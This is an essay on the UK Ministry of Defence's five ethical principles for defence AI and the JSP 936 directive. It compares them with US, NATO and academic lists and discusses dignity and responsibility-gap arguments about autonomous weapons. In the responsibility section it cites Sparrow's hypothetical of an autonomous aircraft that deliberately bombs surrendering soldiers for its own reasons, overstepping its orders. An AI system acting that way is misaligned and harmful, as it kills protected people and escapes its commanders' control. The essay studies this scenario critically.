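# Human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias mitigation and reliability as criteria for defence AI

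## Where the five principles come from and what they say

In June 2022 the United Kingdom's Ministry of Defence adopted five ethical principles for its use of artificial intelligence (AI): human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. They form an annex to the ministry's policy statement *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which accompanied a wider strategy for military AI. The principles apply to every use of AI in defence, "from battlespace to back office", and to the whole life of a system, from first design to disposal. They cover both a program that sifts job applications and one that picks out tanks in drone footage.

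The ministry wrote the principles with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body that worked on the trustworthy use of data and AI. They spent more than 18 months consulting over 100 experts from the armed forces, industry, universities and civil society. According to CDEI's *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), the consultation included critics of defence, and some participants invented future scenarios for military AI and discussed how governments should respond. The ministry also set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, whose members included an engineer from the arms maker BAE Systems and the co-founder of a group that campaigns for limits on weapons. The panel could advise but not decide, and it had no part in the ministry's policy on lethal autonomous weapons or on AI safety. The fact that many experts were consulted is therefore not evidence that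 they endorsed the most contested pages of the statement.

In one plain sentence each, the principles are as follows.

- Human-centricity: the ministry must assess a system's good and bad effects on everyone it touches, including the targets of military action.
- Responsibility: identifiable people must answer for what a system does, and they must have defined means of controlling it.
- Understanding: the people who work with a system or decide about it must understand it well enough for their role, and its designers must build in the means for them to do so.
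- Bias and harm mitigation: those responsible must act early to reduce the risk of unintended bias or harm, and must keep doing so as the system learns, changes or moves to a new task.
- Reliability: the ministry must be able to show that a system works as intended, copes with unexpected inputs and resists attack.

The fifth principle exists in two versions. CDEI's blog summary requires systems to be "safe" as well as reliable, robust and secure, and to be regularly monitored and audited. The ministry's own headline omits "safe" and mentions regular review only in the explanatory text below it. The ministry's version is the authoritative one because the later directive copies it word for word.

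The document that sets out the principles also promotes AI. In it, the UK Ministry of Defence commits to "enable – rather than constrain" adoption and declines to rule out ideas at the concept stage. It expects good development processes to produce safe and responsible results, and accepts that some concepts may prove impossible to deliver responsibly.

### Policy, law and "must"

The principles are UK Ministry of Defence policy. The ministry states in their preamble that they rest on existing law and do not change it. Following the principles therefore does not make an unlawful system lawful, and a lawful system can still fail to meet them.

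In 2022 the ministry only expected its teams to follow the principles. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), a directive better known as Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, turned them into detailed requirements. The ministry published the first part in November 2024, although the UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 24 May 2024* (2024) show that staff already had it by that May. In October 2025 Luke Pollard, a defence minister, told Parliament in an answer reproduced on Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025) page that JSP 936 requires all AI use cases to address safety, ethics and law in line with the five principles.

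In the directive, "must" marks a compulsory action, while "should" marks good practice that staff ought to apply as far as the context allows. For example, each major defence organisation *must* appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, the senior leader accountable for its governance of AI, whereas a large or ethically risky project *should* have an ethics manager.

JSP 936 allows some flexibility even in its "must" requirements. In a cover note, the UK Ministry of Defence calls the directive an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools did not yet exist, and asks organisations that fall short to understand the risk and plan how to comply. Where a requirement is impossible for a particular kind of AI, a team may tailor it, provided that the team assesses and manages the added risk. The directive covers object recognition in surveillance, language models in personnel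 work and software that drafts military plans. Its scope is narrower than "battlespace to back office" suggests, because it excludes public search engines, predictive text on commercial phones, and common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot where the resulting material carries little risk. Users remain responsible for checking what those tools produce.

The directive also does not list permitted and forbidden systems. The ministry holds that compliance depends on how a system does its job, not on what the job is, so the same concept may pass or fail depending on choices made during development. Assessing compliance therefore relies mostly on evidence about particular systems, which is expressed in technical terms.

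### The technical vocabulary

The UK Ministry of Defence describes AI as machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, especially when they learn from data how to do so. To build a system that learns to recognise armoured vehicles, programmers supply thousands of labelled photographs instead of writing out the rules, and an automatic procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers match the labels. JSP 936 requires separate data sets for training, for the developers' tests of whether training has gone far enough, and for verification by a different team. Engineers can trace each requirement in ordinary software to the code that meets it, but they often cannot do this in a learned system, because no line of code contains the rule for recognising a tank.

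The program may not work in conditions that differ from those it learned from. A system's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is designed and shown to work. For a recogniser trained and tested on summer photographs of open country, the domain is open country in summer, and its performance in a snowbound town is unknown until somebody tests it there. If the ministry buys a robot or drone built for civil use, JSP 936 requires the team to identify the "military delta", the gap between the conditions it was designed for and those of war, where an enemy may be trying to make it fail. A system can also make mistakes inside its domain.

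Decision-support systems sort information or recommend actions to a person who decides, as when a planning tool ranks supply routes for a logistics officer. An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes a recent case of each. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, reportedly the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. In the Iran war, a US strike hit a school that an algorithm had reportedly identified as a target. The data were allegedly out of date, and human checks failed to catch the error. If the reports about the school are right, software that only recommends actions can contribute to deaths too, which is a good reason for principles to cover both kinds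 of system.

Meaningful human control is control sufficient for people to direct a system's effects and answer for them. The UK seeks it through "context-appropriate human involvement", which may be live supervision or limits set in advance. The UK Ministry of Defence gives the example of a ship that is under attack from hypersonic weapons and may have to open fire faster than a person could react. In that case, control can lie in operating limits that people set beforehand. The UK's pledge not to develop "fully autonomous" weapons concerns weapons without context-appropriate human involvement, so a ship's gun that picks its own targets within limits set by the crew can fall outside it.

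The remaining terms describe error. Suppose a recogniser examines 10,000 vehicles on a road network, of which 100 are military, a base rate of 1%. It misses 10 of the 100 military vehicles, a false-negative rate of 10%, and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 civilian ones, a false-positive rate of 5%. Only 90 of the 585 vehicles it flags are military, so its precision, the share of flags that are correct, is about 15%, even though both error rates seem acceptable.

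The general formula, with *b* for the base rate, *m* for the false-negative rate and *f* for the false-positive rate, is:

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*]

On a stretch of front where half the vehicles are military, the same software's precision rises to about 95%, though the program has not changed. An accuracy figure from a trial therefore means little to a commander who does not know how common the targets were in that trial. Developers can be misled too. JSP 936 recognises that rare classes may need to appear more often in the data than in the world, so that the model learns to classify them. A trial on data with the same artificial mix would produce a precision figure that operators never see in the field.

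### The law underneath

International humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, governs the use of any weapon in war. The UK Ministry of Defence names four core principles of this law. Distinction requires forces to direct attacks at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians. A recognition system that mistakes a farmer's lorry for an army one can lead its user to breach this principle. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage, so a tool that underestimates how many people live near a target can distort that judgement. Necessity allows only the force that a legitimate military purpose needs. Humanity forbids suffering that serves no such purpose, and a weapon that could not detect a soldier's surrender would violate this principle.

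Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also imposes a duty that applies before any fighting. A state that studies, develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Payroll software needs no such review but is subject to employment, privacy and procurement law. The five principles are meant to cover both kinds of system.

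### The British list beside three others

The British principles had forerunners. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* announced five in February 2020, after 15 months of consultation by an advisory body, the Defense Innovation Board. In October 2021 NATO published six as a baseline for its members, and it restated all six in a later strategy that took account of generative AI. Also in October 2021, Taddeo, McNeish and colleagues published an academic proposal, *Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence in National Defence*. Their list has close ties to the British one because the Ministry of Defence sponsored the research, two of the four authors worked at its science laboratory, and Taddeo sat on its ethics panel. However, the article does not represent the ministry's views, and its principles do not cover the use of physical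 force, which it leaves for later work.

| Subject | UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | U.S. Department of Defense, 2020 | NATO, 2021 | Taddeo and colleagues, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects on people | Human-centricity | No separate principle | No separate principle | Partly under "justified and overridable uses" |
| Who answers | Responsibility | Responsible | Responsibility and accountability | Human moral responsibility |
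| Control and switching off | Control under responsibility; no explicit off-switch | Governable, with power to disengage or deactivate | Governability, with steps such as disengagement or deactivation | Meaningful human control, with a person able to "unplug" the system |
| Understanding | Understanding | Traceable | Explainability and traceability | Just and transparent systems and processes |
| Bias | Bias and harm mitigation | Equitable | Bias mitigation | Just and transparent systems and processes |
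| Dependable working | Reliability | Reliable | Reliability | Reliable AI systems |
| Law | Outside the list, as its foundation | Outside the list, as its foundation | Lawfulness | Outside the list, though "just" includes just war theory |
| Uses of physical force | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |

Only the UK has a principle devoted to the effects of AI on people. The American and NATO lists address bias and unintended consequences, but neither includes a general duty to consider what a system does to everyone it affects. The UK's fourth principle is also broader than its counterparts because it covers any unintended harm, such as a loss of privacy, as well as bias.

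The clearest omission from the British principles is a requirement for an off-switch. The U.S. Department of Defense requires the ability to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour, and NATO has nearly the same clause. JSP 936 partly fills the gap by requiring the UK Ministry of Defence to take an operational system out of use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds. But it does not require engineers to build in the means to stop a system at once, which would matter for a drone already in flight. The UK has still committed itself to governability as a member of NATO.

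NATO lists lawfulness as one of its principles, whereas the UK and the US treat the law as the basis for theirs. NATO also states that its principles do not change existing obligations. The practical difference is small, but the British approach has one advantage. JSP 936 tells teams that they will almost always have to balance the principles against one another, and leaving lawfulness off the list makes it clear that legality is not something to balance.

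Taddeo and colleagues add a prior question about whether to use AI for the task at all. Their first principle requires a justification for either using AI or declining to use it, since underuse has drawbacks too, and it requires that people be able to reverse the decision. The British text makes a similar point under human-centricity, where the ministry accepts that some systems may be unethical to use and that there may be a strong ethical case for using others. Taddeo and colleagues also require that, at a minimum, somebody understand how the system works and be able to unplug it in time, which rules out "fire and forget" uses.

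Taddeo and colleagues arrived at that minimum by criticising the draft principles that the Defense Innovation Board recommended to the US Department of Defense. In the version it adopted, the department changed "avoid" unintended bias to "minimize" it, and asked for an appropriate understanding among "relevant personnel", a broader group than the draft's technical experts. Taddeo and colleagues also object that "appropriate" human judgement is too vague a standard, especially for systems whose behaviour is hard to understand or predict, and this criticism applies to both versions.

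All three official lists use "appropriate" or "appropriately" to qualify what they require. US personnel are to exercise "appropriate levels of judgment", NATO's applications are to be "appropriately understandable", and British systems must be "appropriately understood" by relevant individuals. Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo (2025) argue in *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* that defence organisations have moved from principles to practical guidance and neglected the step between, working out what each principle specifically requires. JSP 936 leaves much of that work to project teams. For the principle of understanding, for instance, a team must identify each group that deals with a system and analyse how much that group needs to know.

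## Human-centricity and the effects on people

In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence sets out a procedure for human-centricity. A project team must identify everyone who interacts with the system or is affected by it, including civilians and the targets of military action. For a drone that searches a town for enemy fighters, the list would include the crew, the analysts who watch its footage, the fighters and the residents it films. The team must then assess the effects on each group, make them as positive as possible and show that the benefits outweigh any harm. It must do this for every mode of operation and level of autonomy. If the drone can either fire only with an operator's approval or fire on its own, the residents face different risks in each mode, so the team must assess both.

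For weapons, the directive separates harmful effects from intended military ones, so the death of a fighter the crew meant to kill does not count as a harm. The team should still demonstrate that the benefit of using AI outweighs any wider damage, judged on the information available at the time. The natural way to assess that benefit is to compare the operation with the same operation without AI.

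The directive tells teams to consider at least "the seven factors associated with Human Security", but lists eight: personal or physical, political, economic, cultural or community, health, food, environmental or climate, and informational. Human security is an approach that considers the safety of people and communities as well as that of states. According to a separate directive, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Human Security in Defence* (JSP 985, 2024), the United Nations Development Programme named seven factors in 1994 and the UK added information. The ministry calls the result "seven plus one". Wavell Room's *The Logic of Human Security and Why it Matters* (2026) states that the UK was the first country to make human security formal military policy, in 2019.

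Because of the miscount, *What does Human Centricity mean in the context of AI development*, a training card produced with the ministry's science laboratory, lists only seven factors. It omits "information", the factor most relevant to software that filters what people see or writes text for them.

The factors also suit some systems better than others. They came from work on poverty and conflict, and they raise good questions about a drone flying over a town, such as whether residents will stop going to market. A companion card, *What does it mean to assess and consider Human Centricity*, extends the physical harm factor to the operator's home, where the long-term effects of using a system could make domestic violence more likely. The factors suit office software less well. Food security has little bearing on software used for promotions, and there is no heading for fair treatment at work.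 The list is open-ended, so a team can add any missing factor it notices.

### Three readings of the principle

"Human-centricity" could mean that a system is easy for its operators to use, that it serves the welfare of everyone it affects, or that it respects each of them as a person. Suppose the army buys software that ranks captains for promotion, using their appraisals and past postings, and a board of officers makes the final decision.

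The training card requires a balance of effects on everyone, "not just the operator", so the principle covers more than usability. Usable software would let the board read the ranking, see what moved a captain up or down, and overrule it easily, but it could still rank captains unjustly.

If the principle is about welfare, the team must also consider the captains, their families and the soldiers the new majors will command. The team would compare the software with the board's record without it. Better majors and weeks of saved work could outweigh some mistaken rankings.

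The army has to respect each captain as an individual, even if the software improves promotions overall. Suppose the software marks one captain down because officers with similar postings have tended to leave the army early. Even if the prediction is accurate on average, she can object that the board is judging her by what other people did. To respect her, the army would have to tell her that it used software, give her reasons she can contest, and have somebody consider her own record.

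JSP 936 supports parts of this last reading. It gives personnel software as an example of AI that needs extra governance because it directly affects people, and it requires clearly signposted routes to redress wherever AI may affect human well-being. But the principle itself leans towards welfare. The UK Ministry of Defence's 2022 statement says that people must be treated with respect, and defines this as "assessing and carefully considering the effects" on them. The companion card also calls for a cost-benefit analysis. Its first question is whether the system enhances human life and wellbeing, which the card calls deontological (about duties rather than results), although the question is about results. Under this procedure, the captain's objection is one cost among others, and a large enough benefit would override it.

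### Respect for the targets of an attack

The UK Ministry of Defence includes "targets of military action" among the people who "must be treated with respect". If respect means making the effects on people as positive as possible, this requirement sounds odd, since an attack is intended to kill, injure or capture its targets. The ministry qualifies the requirement with the phrase "taking account of military necessity", and JSP 936 leaves intended effects out of its list of harms.

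A target still has the protections of the law of war, such as the chance to surrender, and military necessity does not weaken them. *How do we balance military effectiveness with broader impacts on humans*, another card in the training set, describes necessity as prohibiting pointless destruction and never authorising an army to do whatever it takes to win.

The principle adds a duty for designers to list targets as one of the groups the system affects and to assess what it does to them. This addition is modest but useful, because a designer who has to write down what happens to a fighter who drops his rifle must find out whether the software can detect that he has dropped it.

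Applied in full, human security would require much more. *Human security in future military operations* contrasts it with the law of war, which tolerates civilian deaths when they are necessary to a military objective (though it forbids deliberate attacks on civilians and excessive harm to them). From a human security perspective, soldiers may kill combatants only where this is necessary to protect civilians. That rule would forbid many lawful attacks, such as one on a supply column far from any town. The UK Ministry of Defence has not adopted it. JSP 985 presents human security as a way to understand populations, reduce harm to them and help British forces "to fight and win". In the AI directive, the factors are a checklist and do not limit whom those forces may attack.

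### Whether a machine's decision to kill violates dignity

Some critics hold that respect rules out certain ways of killing even a lawful target. *Autonomous weapon systems* (2018), a post by the International Committee of the Red Cross on its blog, connects this view with Immanuel Kant's idea that nobody should treat a human being as a mere object.

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017), Christof Heyns, a lawyer and former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, gives a detailed version of the argument. He distinguishes two questions. The first, "Can they do it?", is whether autonomous weapons can follow the rules of war at least as well as people do. The second, "Should they do it?", remains even if they can, and it concerns the people whom the law allows an army to kill as well as those it protects.

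Heyns argues that a decision to kill requires a person to consider whether force is necessary in the case at hand. He draws on the philosopher Peter Asaro, who holds that people cannot delegate a power they do not have. Since nobody has the authority to kill without applying their mind, such authority cannot be handed to a machine. The programmer of an autonomous weapon does think about killing, but in advance and about hypothetical people. Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature condemns a category of offenders before any judge has heard their cases.

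On this view, the target becomes an object to be destroyed, without even a slim hope of appealing to an enemy's humanity. Heyns gives the example of Franz Stigler, a German pilot who could have shot down a damaged Allied bomber in December 1943 but escorted it to safety instead. A machine set to use all the force the law allows would have shot the bomber down.

Heyns rejects killing without meaningful human control, even if it would save lives, but he does not reject all AI in weapons. His argument concerns only force against people, so it largely does not apply to a ship's gun that shoots down missiles. He also accepts that a weapon could enter a building and attack one commander whom a person had identified, if it struck soon after launch and within a confined space.

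That last claim is the most disputed. *Killed by Robot or Human* (Perišić, 2025) surveys the replies, the bluntest of which is "when you are dead, you are dead". The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that machines might commit fewer atrocities than soldiers because they feel no fear, anger or desire for revenge. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that soldiers' dignity is at stake, because they know what to expect in war and can usually opt out. He thinks only civilians' dignity could plausibly be violated. If so, there would be a strong argument for a weapon that killed fewer civilians. But Birnbacher's point about soldiers is weak, because many conscripts cannot opt out.

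Others argue that dignity might count in favour of autonomous weapons if they killed more quickly. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* points out that imprecise weapons have often left people to die slowly and without medical care.

Heyns argues that the right to life protects a "dignified life" and not just biological survival, so the number of lives saved cannot settle whether machine killing is acceptable. This argument will not persuade anyone who doubts that machine killing is especially undignified. Lim (2019), in *Killer Robots and Human Dignity*, objects that merely asserting a threat to dignity begs the question. A soldier under artillery fire cannot plead with the gunner any more than a machine's target can plead with the machine. Heyns admits that most targets have no real chance of mercy, but argues that being able to hope for it still has value.

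A better answer to Arkin is that outcomes matter, but he may not have counted all of them. In *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, evidence submitted to a parliamentary committee, Enemark argues that AI could reduce wrongful harm in each incident and still increase the total by making conflicts escalate faster. For example, if a weapon halved civilian deaths per strike but led commanders to order three times as many strikes, civilian deaths would rise by half. Enemark also objects that advocates compare machines with the poor record of human soldiers rather than with what soldiers might achieve if they improved.

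The outcome-based case is strongest where a system has been shown to spare civilians and does not lead to more fighting. Rejecting the system then means letting people die so that someone else's decision is made in a particular way. The dignity argument is a good reason to keep a person responsible for each decision to kill, but it does not show that this is justified however many lives are lost as a result.

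The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) raises a practical difficulty using the example of an armed drone that can switch between remote control and autonomy. Only the operator would know which mode the drone was in when it killed someone, so nobody else could tell whether the killing had violated the victim's dignity. The article concedes that a secret violation is still a violation. But if the mode matters morally, the armed forces need a reliable record of which one was used.

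### When it might be unethical not to use AI

The case for machines that spare civilians is part of a broader claim by the UK Ministry of Defence that in some cases it "might be unethical not to use AI". Bomb disposal is an easy example, because a robot that takes a soldier's place beside the bomb removes a risk to life and threatens hardly anyone else. The claim is harder to defend for weapons, but some philosophers support autonomous weapons on similar grounds, as in the Blog of the APA's *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022).

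The claim that defence ministries have a duty to adopt AI that reduces harm is right in principle, because declining to use a tool can also harm people. Whether it holds for a given system depends on the alternative. Suppose a targeting aid reduces mistaken strikes by a fifth, while better training for analysts would reduce them by a third. The aid improves on current practice, but the ministry has no duty to buy it if it can provide the training instead. Evidence of the benefit must also come from conditions like those of actual use.

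Who benefits also matters. Heyns cites a stricter standard from the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights, which would allow new weapons technologies only if they strengthen the protection of the right to life "of those affected". A system that made British soldiers safer and exposed villagers to more danger might pass a test of total benefit but would be hard to defend under the commission's standard.

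### "How", not "what"

The UK Ministry of Defence's optimism about AI also shapes its view of which projects to consider. The ministry considers it impossible to list acceptable and unacceptable systems because it judges compliance by how a system works rather than what it does.

In its 2022 statement, the UK Ministry of Defence argues that early limits on AI would be arbitrary and would soon be out of date. It compares AI to electricity, observing that people who plan a major system begin by deciding what they want to achieve, not by debating whether electricity can be safe, and that engineers deal with the hazards during design, manufacture and use.

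This view has some merit. Whether the promotion software is acceptable could depend on whether it gives captains reasons and a right of appeal, but a ban on "AI in promotions" would rule it out either way. Even Heyns thinks a ban on every form of autonomy in weapons is unlikely to work well.

The analogy fails where people object to the purpose itself. Making an electric chair perfectly safe for the prison staff does not answer an opponent of the death penalty. Similarly, better sensors and more testing do not answer someone who believes that no machine should choose which people to kill. Putting a person back in charge of that choice would answer the objection, but the machine would then no longer be doing what the critic wanted to forbid.

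Heyns also argues for ruling out some weapons in advance, even if particular uses would be harmless. An army could lay an anti-personnel mine lawfully in some situations, but the risk of misuse is so high that a general ban is justified. He worries that reviews of individual cases will miss the cumulative effect of many small transfers of control to machines. Enemark sees a related danger in the design of a single system if its operator can give it control over firing by flicking a switch. The switch creates a temptation to hand over control, and it makes human control less meaningful even while it is off.

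The UK Ministry of Defence has not kept strictly to its own position. In 2022 it conceded that some concepts may prove impossible to deliver responsibly. In 2024 it went further: although it thought success much more likely, it accepted that a concept might be "fundamentally and intrinsically incapable" of responsible delivery, which would mean the fault lies in the system itself.

The UK Ministry of Defence already rules out weapons without context-appropriate human involvement because it holds that they could satisfy neither the law of war nor its own ethical principles. In international talks, it also wants states to set out the characteristics that would make it "inherently impossible" for a system to comply with the law. The resulting list would identify systems to avoid by their features instead of their product names.

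The dispute is therefore mostly about timing and the burden of proof. The ministry lets an idea proceed until somebody shows that it cannot be made acceptable, by which time the ministry may have spent years and a great deal of money on it. Its critics want the most dangerous ideas stopped before then. The ministry's approach is sensible for office software, where mistakes are usually reversible, but the critics have the better case on weapons that choose human targets, and the ministry concedes part of that case in its own exception.

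### What the weighing lacks

Most systems will fall outside any such exception, so the result depends on weighing benefits against harms. JSP 936 requires this weighing but gives no method for it.

The harms and benefits are hard to compare because they have no common unit. Enemark asks how anyone could measure the value of a human life against that of a military objective. The human security factors make this harder, since a team may have to compare damage to a shrine with a week's loss of clean water and a faster end to a siege. People make such judgements all the time and can do so rationally without a common unit. But two competent teams could reach opposite conclusions from the same facts, and a team eager to proceed can usually find a way to argue that the benefits are greater.

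There is also no rule for distributing harm. *Humanitarian Assistance AI*, a training case from the same set as the cards, describes software that allocates food, water and medical supplies after a disaster. The software favours towns over rural and marginalised communities, whose needs are often greater. The case includes the question of whether the team should change the model even though it seems more efficient overall, but gives no answer.

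Some invented numbers show what is at stake. Suppose plan A reaches 90,000 people in a town and 2,000 in the surrounding villages, while plan B reaches 80,000 and 8,000. Plan A helps 4,000 more people in total, but plan B helps four times as many villagers. If helping one villager counts for *w* times as much as helping one townsperson, plan B is better when:

6,000*w* > 10,000, or *w* > 1.67

A planner who thinks the villagers' need is twice as great should choose plan B, and one who counts everybody equally should choose plan A. The arithmetic is easy once somebody has chosen *w*, but the directive does not specify *w* or who should choose it. It leaves the same gap when a system moves risk from soldiers to civilians or makes more mistakes about one group than another.

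Finally, the people who bear the harm have little say. JSP 936 requires a culture in which staff of any rank feel safe raising concerns about an AI system, but it has no equivalent requirement to consult civilians. In JSP 985, the UK Ministry of Defence calls for engagement with communities about their protection needs only "where feasible". Secrecy and danger will often rule this out before an attack, and an army cannot reasonably be expected to consult enemy fighters. However, long before deploying a system, a team could talk to people who have lived through earlier wars or to aid organisations that know the region.

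The promised routes to redress are also easier for some people to use than others. A captain who objects to her ranking can find the complaints procedure and a colleague to help her. A villager whose house was wrongly marked as a weapons store may not know that software was involved, and the public version of the directive leaves out the name of the internal policy that explains how to seek redress. In *Humanitarian Assistance AI*, aid recipients and the charities working beside the army noticed that rural areas were getting too little aid, but only after the software was in use.

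## Responsibility and human control

Someone harmed by an AI-enabled system can get redress only if another person is accountable for what the system did. Under the second principle, someone must always be accountable. The UK Ministry of Defence wants responsibility for each element of a system to be clear from development to decommissioning, even where several suppliers built the parts.

In JSP 936, the UK Ministry of Defence requires the governance chain, the line of senior people who oversee a project, to identify who is responsible for each factor that affects an AI system's results, such as the correctness of its training data. They must also make sure that the division of responsibilities is agreed. Responsibility does not rest solely with the operator or with the duty holder, the person who manages an activity that could put lives at risk.

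For every agreed context of use, the ministry also requires a statement of where people exercise control and who is ultimately responsible for the system. For an armed drone, the statement might explain that a commander sets the search area, that an operator approves each strike, and that nobody can recall a missile after launch. The last item is included because the 2022 policy requires the statement to cover the limits of human control as well as its means. If the unit later moves the drone from open country to farmland, somebody must re-examine how people control it and who is responsible for it. When one organisation hands a system to another, the senior officer responsible for AI at the receiving organisation must understand and accept the risk.

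Nobody may deploy or use a system without clear lines of responsibility. The most demanding condition is that the duty holder should not accept those lines unless satisfied that they can exercise "control commensurate with the various risks". Weak control may be enough for stock-keeping software, whose mistakes a clerk can correct the next day, but not for a drone that can kill within seconds. This condition appears in the 2022 policy, but JSP 936 does not repeat it among its requirements for responsibility. The omission is a pity because the condition gives a named person clear grounds to refuse.

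Other countries also insist on individual responsibility. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) commits Australia to preserving individual accountability for decisions and outcomes that involve AI.

### Cause, control, accountability and blame

People use "responsible" for several relations between a person and an outcome. A person *causes* an outcome if it would not have happened without something they did. They *control* it if they can determine whether it happens. They are *accountable* for it if others may demand an explanation from them and expect them to put things right. They are *blameworthy* if they meant harm, were careless or took a risk they should have refused.

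A person can be accountable without being blameworthy. *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (Himmelreich, 2019) gives the example of a mountain rescue commander who orders a risky attempt to save an injured climber. The climber and a ranger die. The commander has to answer for the decision, and perhaps apologise, but deserves blame only if the decision was reckless or negligent. The British armed forces already separate causes from blame in the Defence Accident Investigation Branch's "no-blame" inquiries, which examine why an accident happened and may cover accidents involving AI.

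A hypothetical case shows how the four relations can apply to different people. An image-recognition system identifies military vehicles in drone footage and recommends targets to an operator. It misidentifies a farmer's water tanker as an army fuel truck, the operator approves a strike, and the farmer dies.

| Person | Part in the strike | What they controlled | When they would be to blame |
|---|---|---|---|
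| Data labeller | Gave civilian tankers and army fuel trucks the same label, because the instructions offered only one | Their own labels, but not the list of categories | If they noticed the problem and hid it |
| Supplier | Wrote the instructions and mentioned poor results on tankers in an appendix | The categories, the data and the warnings | If they played down a weakness they knew about |
| Tester | Ran trials on roads with almost no farm traffic | The choice of trials | If they approved the system for conditions they had not tried |
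| Commander | Sent the drone over farmland | Where, when and whether to use it | If they knew, or should have found out, that nobody had tested it there |
| Operator | Approved the strike after 15 seconds | The final approval, based on one image and a label | If they ignored a sign that the vehicle was civilian |

All five helped to cause the death, and each should have to explain their part in it. Yet none intended it, and possibly none did anything seriously wrong. The operator was closest to the death but had little information, while the commander could have kept the drone away from farmland.

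JSP 936 covers several of these links. Project teams must record where data came from at every stage between collection and use, and should show that the labels are accurate. A separate team must verify the model. Another card from the ministry's training set, *What does Responsibility mean in the context of AI development*, recommends ways to trace each decision back to a person or team, and extends risk ownership to suppliers. The card also raises but does not answer the most important question for the operator in this case, which is how far people remain responsible for what they do under an AI system's guidance.

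### The responsibility-gap argument

Naming people in advance does not make it fair to hold them responsible. Some philosophers argue that no one can fairly be held responsible for what certain machines do, which they call a responsibility gap.

Matthias (2004) argues in *The responsibility gap* that the operating manual of an ordinary machine passes control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing how the machine will behave. If the machine follows the manual, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it departs from the manual, the manufacturer is. A machine that keeps learning disrupts this division of responsibility. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor, so he misses an important meeting. The operator gave no command that caused the delay, and the manufacturer could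 not have predicted it because the lift had changed its own settings since leaving the factory.

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) applies similar reasoning to war. In Sparrow's example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It acts for reasons of its own, such as to avoid having to guard prisoners, and has not malfunctioned or misread its orders. Sparrow asks whom a court should try for the crime. Together, the two papers give the following argument.

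1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had enough control over it.
2. Designers and commanders do not have enough control over what a sufficiently autonomous weapon attacks.
3. Therefore, neither designers nor commanders are responsible for the wrongful deaths it causes.
4. The weapon is not responsible either, because responsibility requires the possibility of punishment, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.
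5. Therefore, nobody is responsible.
6. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, typically, nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes.
7. Therefore, it is wrong to fight with such weapons.

In support of the third step, Sparrow argues that blaming the designers would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. Blaming the commander would be fair if the weapon were merely inaccurate, since an officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will miss. But if the weapon chooses its own targets, the commander would be taking the blame for the weapon's choice. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to fully control them but are too young to bear responsibility themselves.

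He bases the sixth step on respect for the dead. Killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and their relatives deserve to know who decided and why. Robillard (2017) points out in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that this objection differs from worries about the spread of such weapons or their abuse by states. If sound, it would apply even to a responsible army that guards its weapons well.

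The argument applies to fewer systems than its conclusion suggests. Sparrow accepts that the autonomous weapons of his day were like long-range artillery, so he applies it mainly to future machines. Matthias's version covers simpler software but is strongest for systems that keep learning in use. If engineers stop a model from learning further before release, testers can study the same model that troops will use, though they still cannot read its reasoning.

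Sparrow extends the problem to systems that leave the final decision to a person. He describes a fighter pilot whose display uses AI to sort aircraft into friends and enemies, and asks whether we can still hold the pilot responsible if the display is wrong and the pilot fires. The operator who approved the strike on the water tanker is in the same position.

### Which premise each reply denies

Himmelreich rejects the second premise as it applies to commanders. On his definition, a commander controls an outcome if there is an order they can give that meets two conditions:

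- if they gave the order, the outcome would occur in all relevantly similar situations;
- if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of them.

Suppose a commander orders a drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and the drone bombs surrendering soldiers. The commander did not control that particular bombing, because in a slightly different situation the drone might have attacked something else or nothing. But the commander did control whether anybody in the region was at risk of being attacked by the drone, because nobody would have been without the order.

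Himmelreich and Matthias disagree about risk. Matthias thinks that a statistical fact, such as 97% of lifts running close to their best performance, does not help to establish who is responsible when a lift fails. Himmelreich holds that control over a risk is enough to make a person responsible for taking it.

One objection is that the soldiers' families want somebody to answer for these deaths, not for a risk. Himmelreich replies with the case of a killer who starts a machine that will kill one of two captives at random. The killer does not control which captive dies but is plainly responsible. The comparison is only partly convincing, because the killer wanted somebody innocent to die and the commander did not. It supports holding the commander accountable, but whether the commander also deserves blame depends on what they knew and how carefully they decided. Himmelreich accepts this, limits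 his claim to commanders who had a real choice about using the weapon, and mostly sets aside the question of what they must know.

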